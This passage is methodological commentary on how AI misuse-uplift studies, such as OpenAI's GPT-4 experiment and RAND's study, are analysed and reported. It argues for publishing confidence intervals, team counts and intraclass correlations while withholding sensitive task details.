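An OpenAI experiment that Walsh reviewed alongside RAND's shows how much a result can depend on the choice of analysis. Participants worked individually, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift in finding information. OpenAI had applied a correction that made the significance test stricter, and critics objected that the results would have been significant without it. This dispute would have mattered much less if OpenAI had reported an interval for the size of the uplift and compared it with a limit chosen in advance.

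The scoring also gave participants who missed an early step no credit for later steps, even correct ones. Someone who knew most of the answer could therefore score about the same as someone who knew none of it, and readers could not tell this from the averages alone.

Existing standards would not require developers to disclose the facts that matter most in a team-based study. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their 28 reporting criteria for tests of the model alone, and none covers randomization or clustering. Their provisional advice on uplift studies is more useful. It covers compliance, recruitment, and what the sample was large enough to show. It doesn't mention the intraclass correlation, although the 2026 guidelines do. Neither document recommends reporting how many participants knew someone in the other arm.

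Developers can reasonably withhold some details of a misuse study, since a full account of the task could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing its statement in the report. But the number of teams, the size of each arm, the intraclass correlation and the confidence interval can't help anyone build a weapon. RAND concealed its models' names and the wording of its most sensitive prompts but still published every cell's score.
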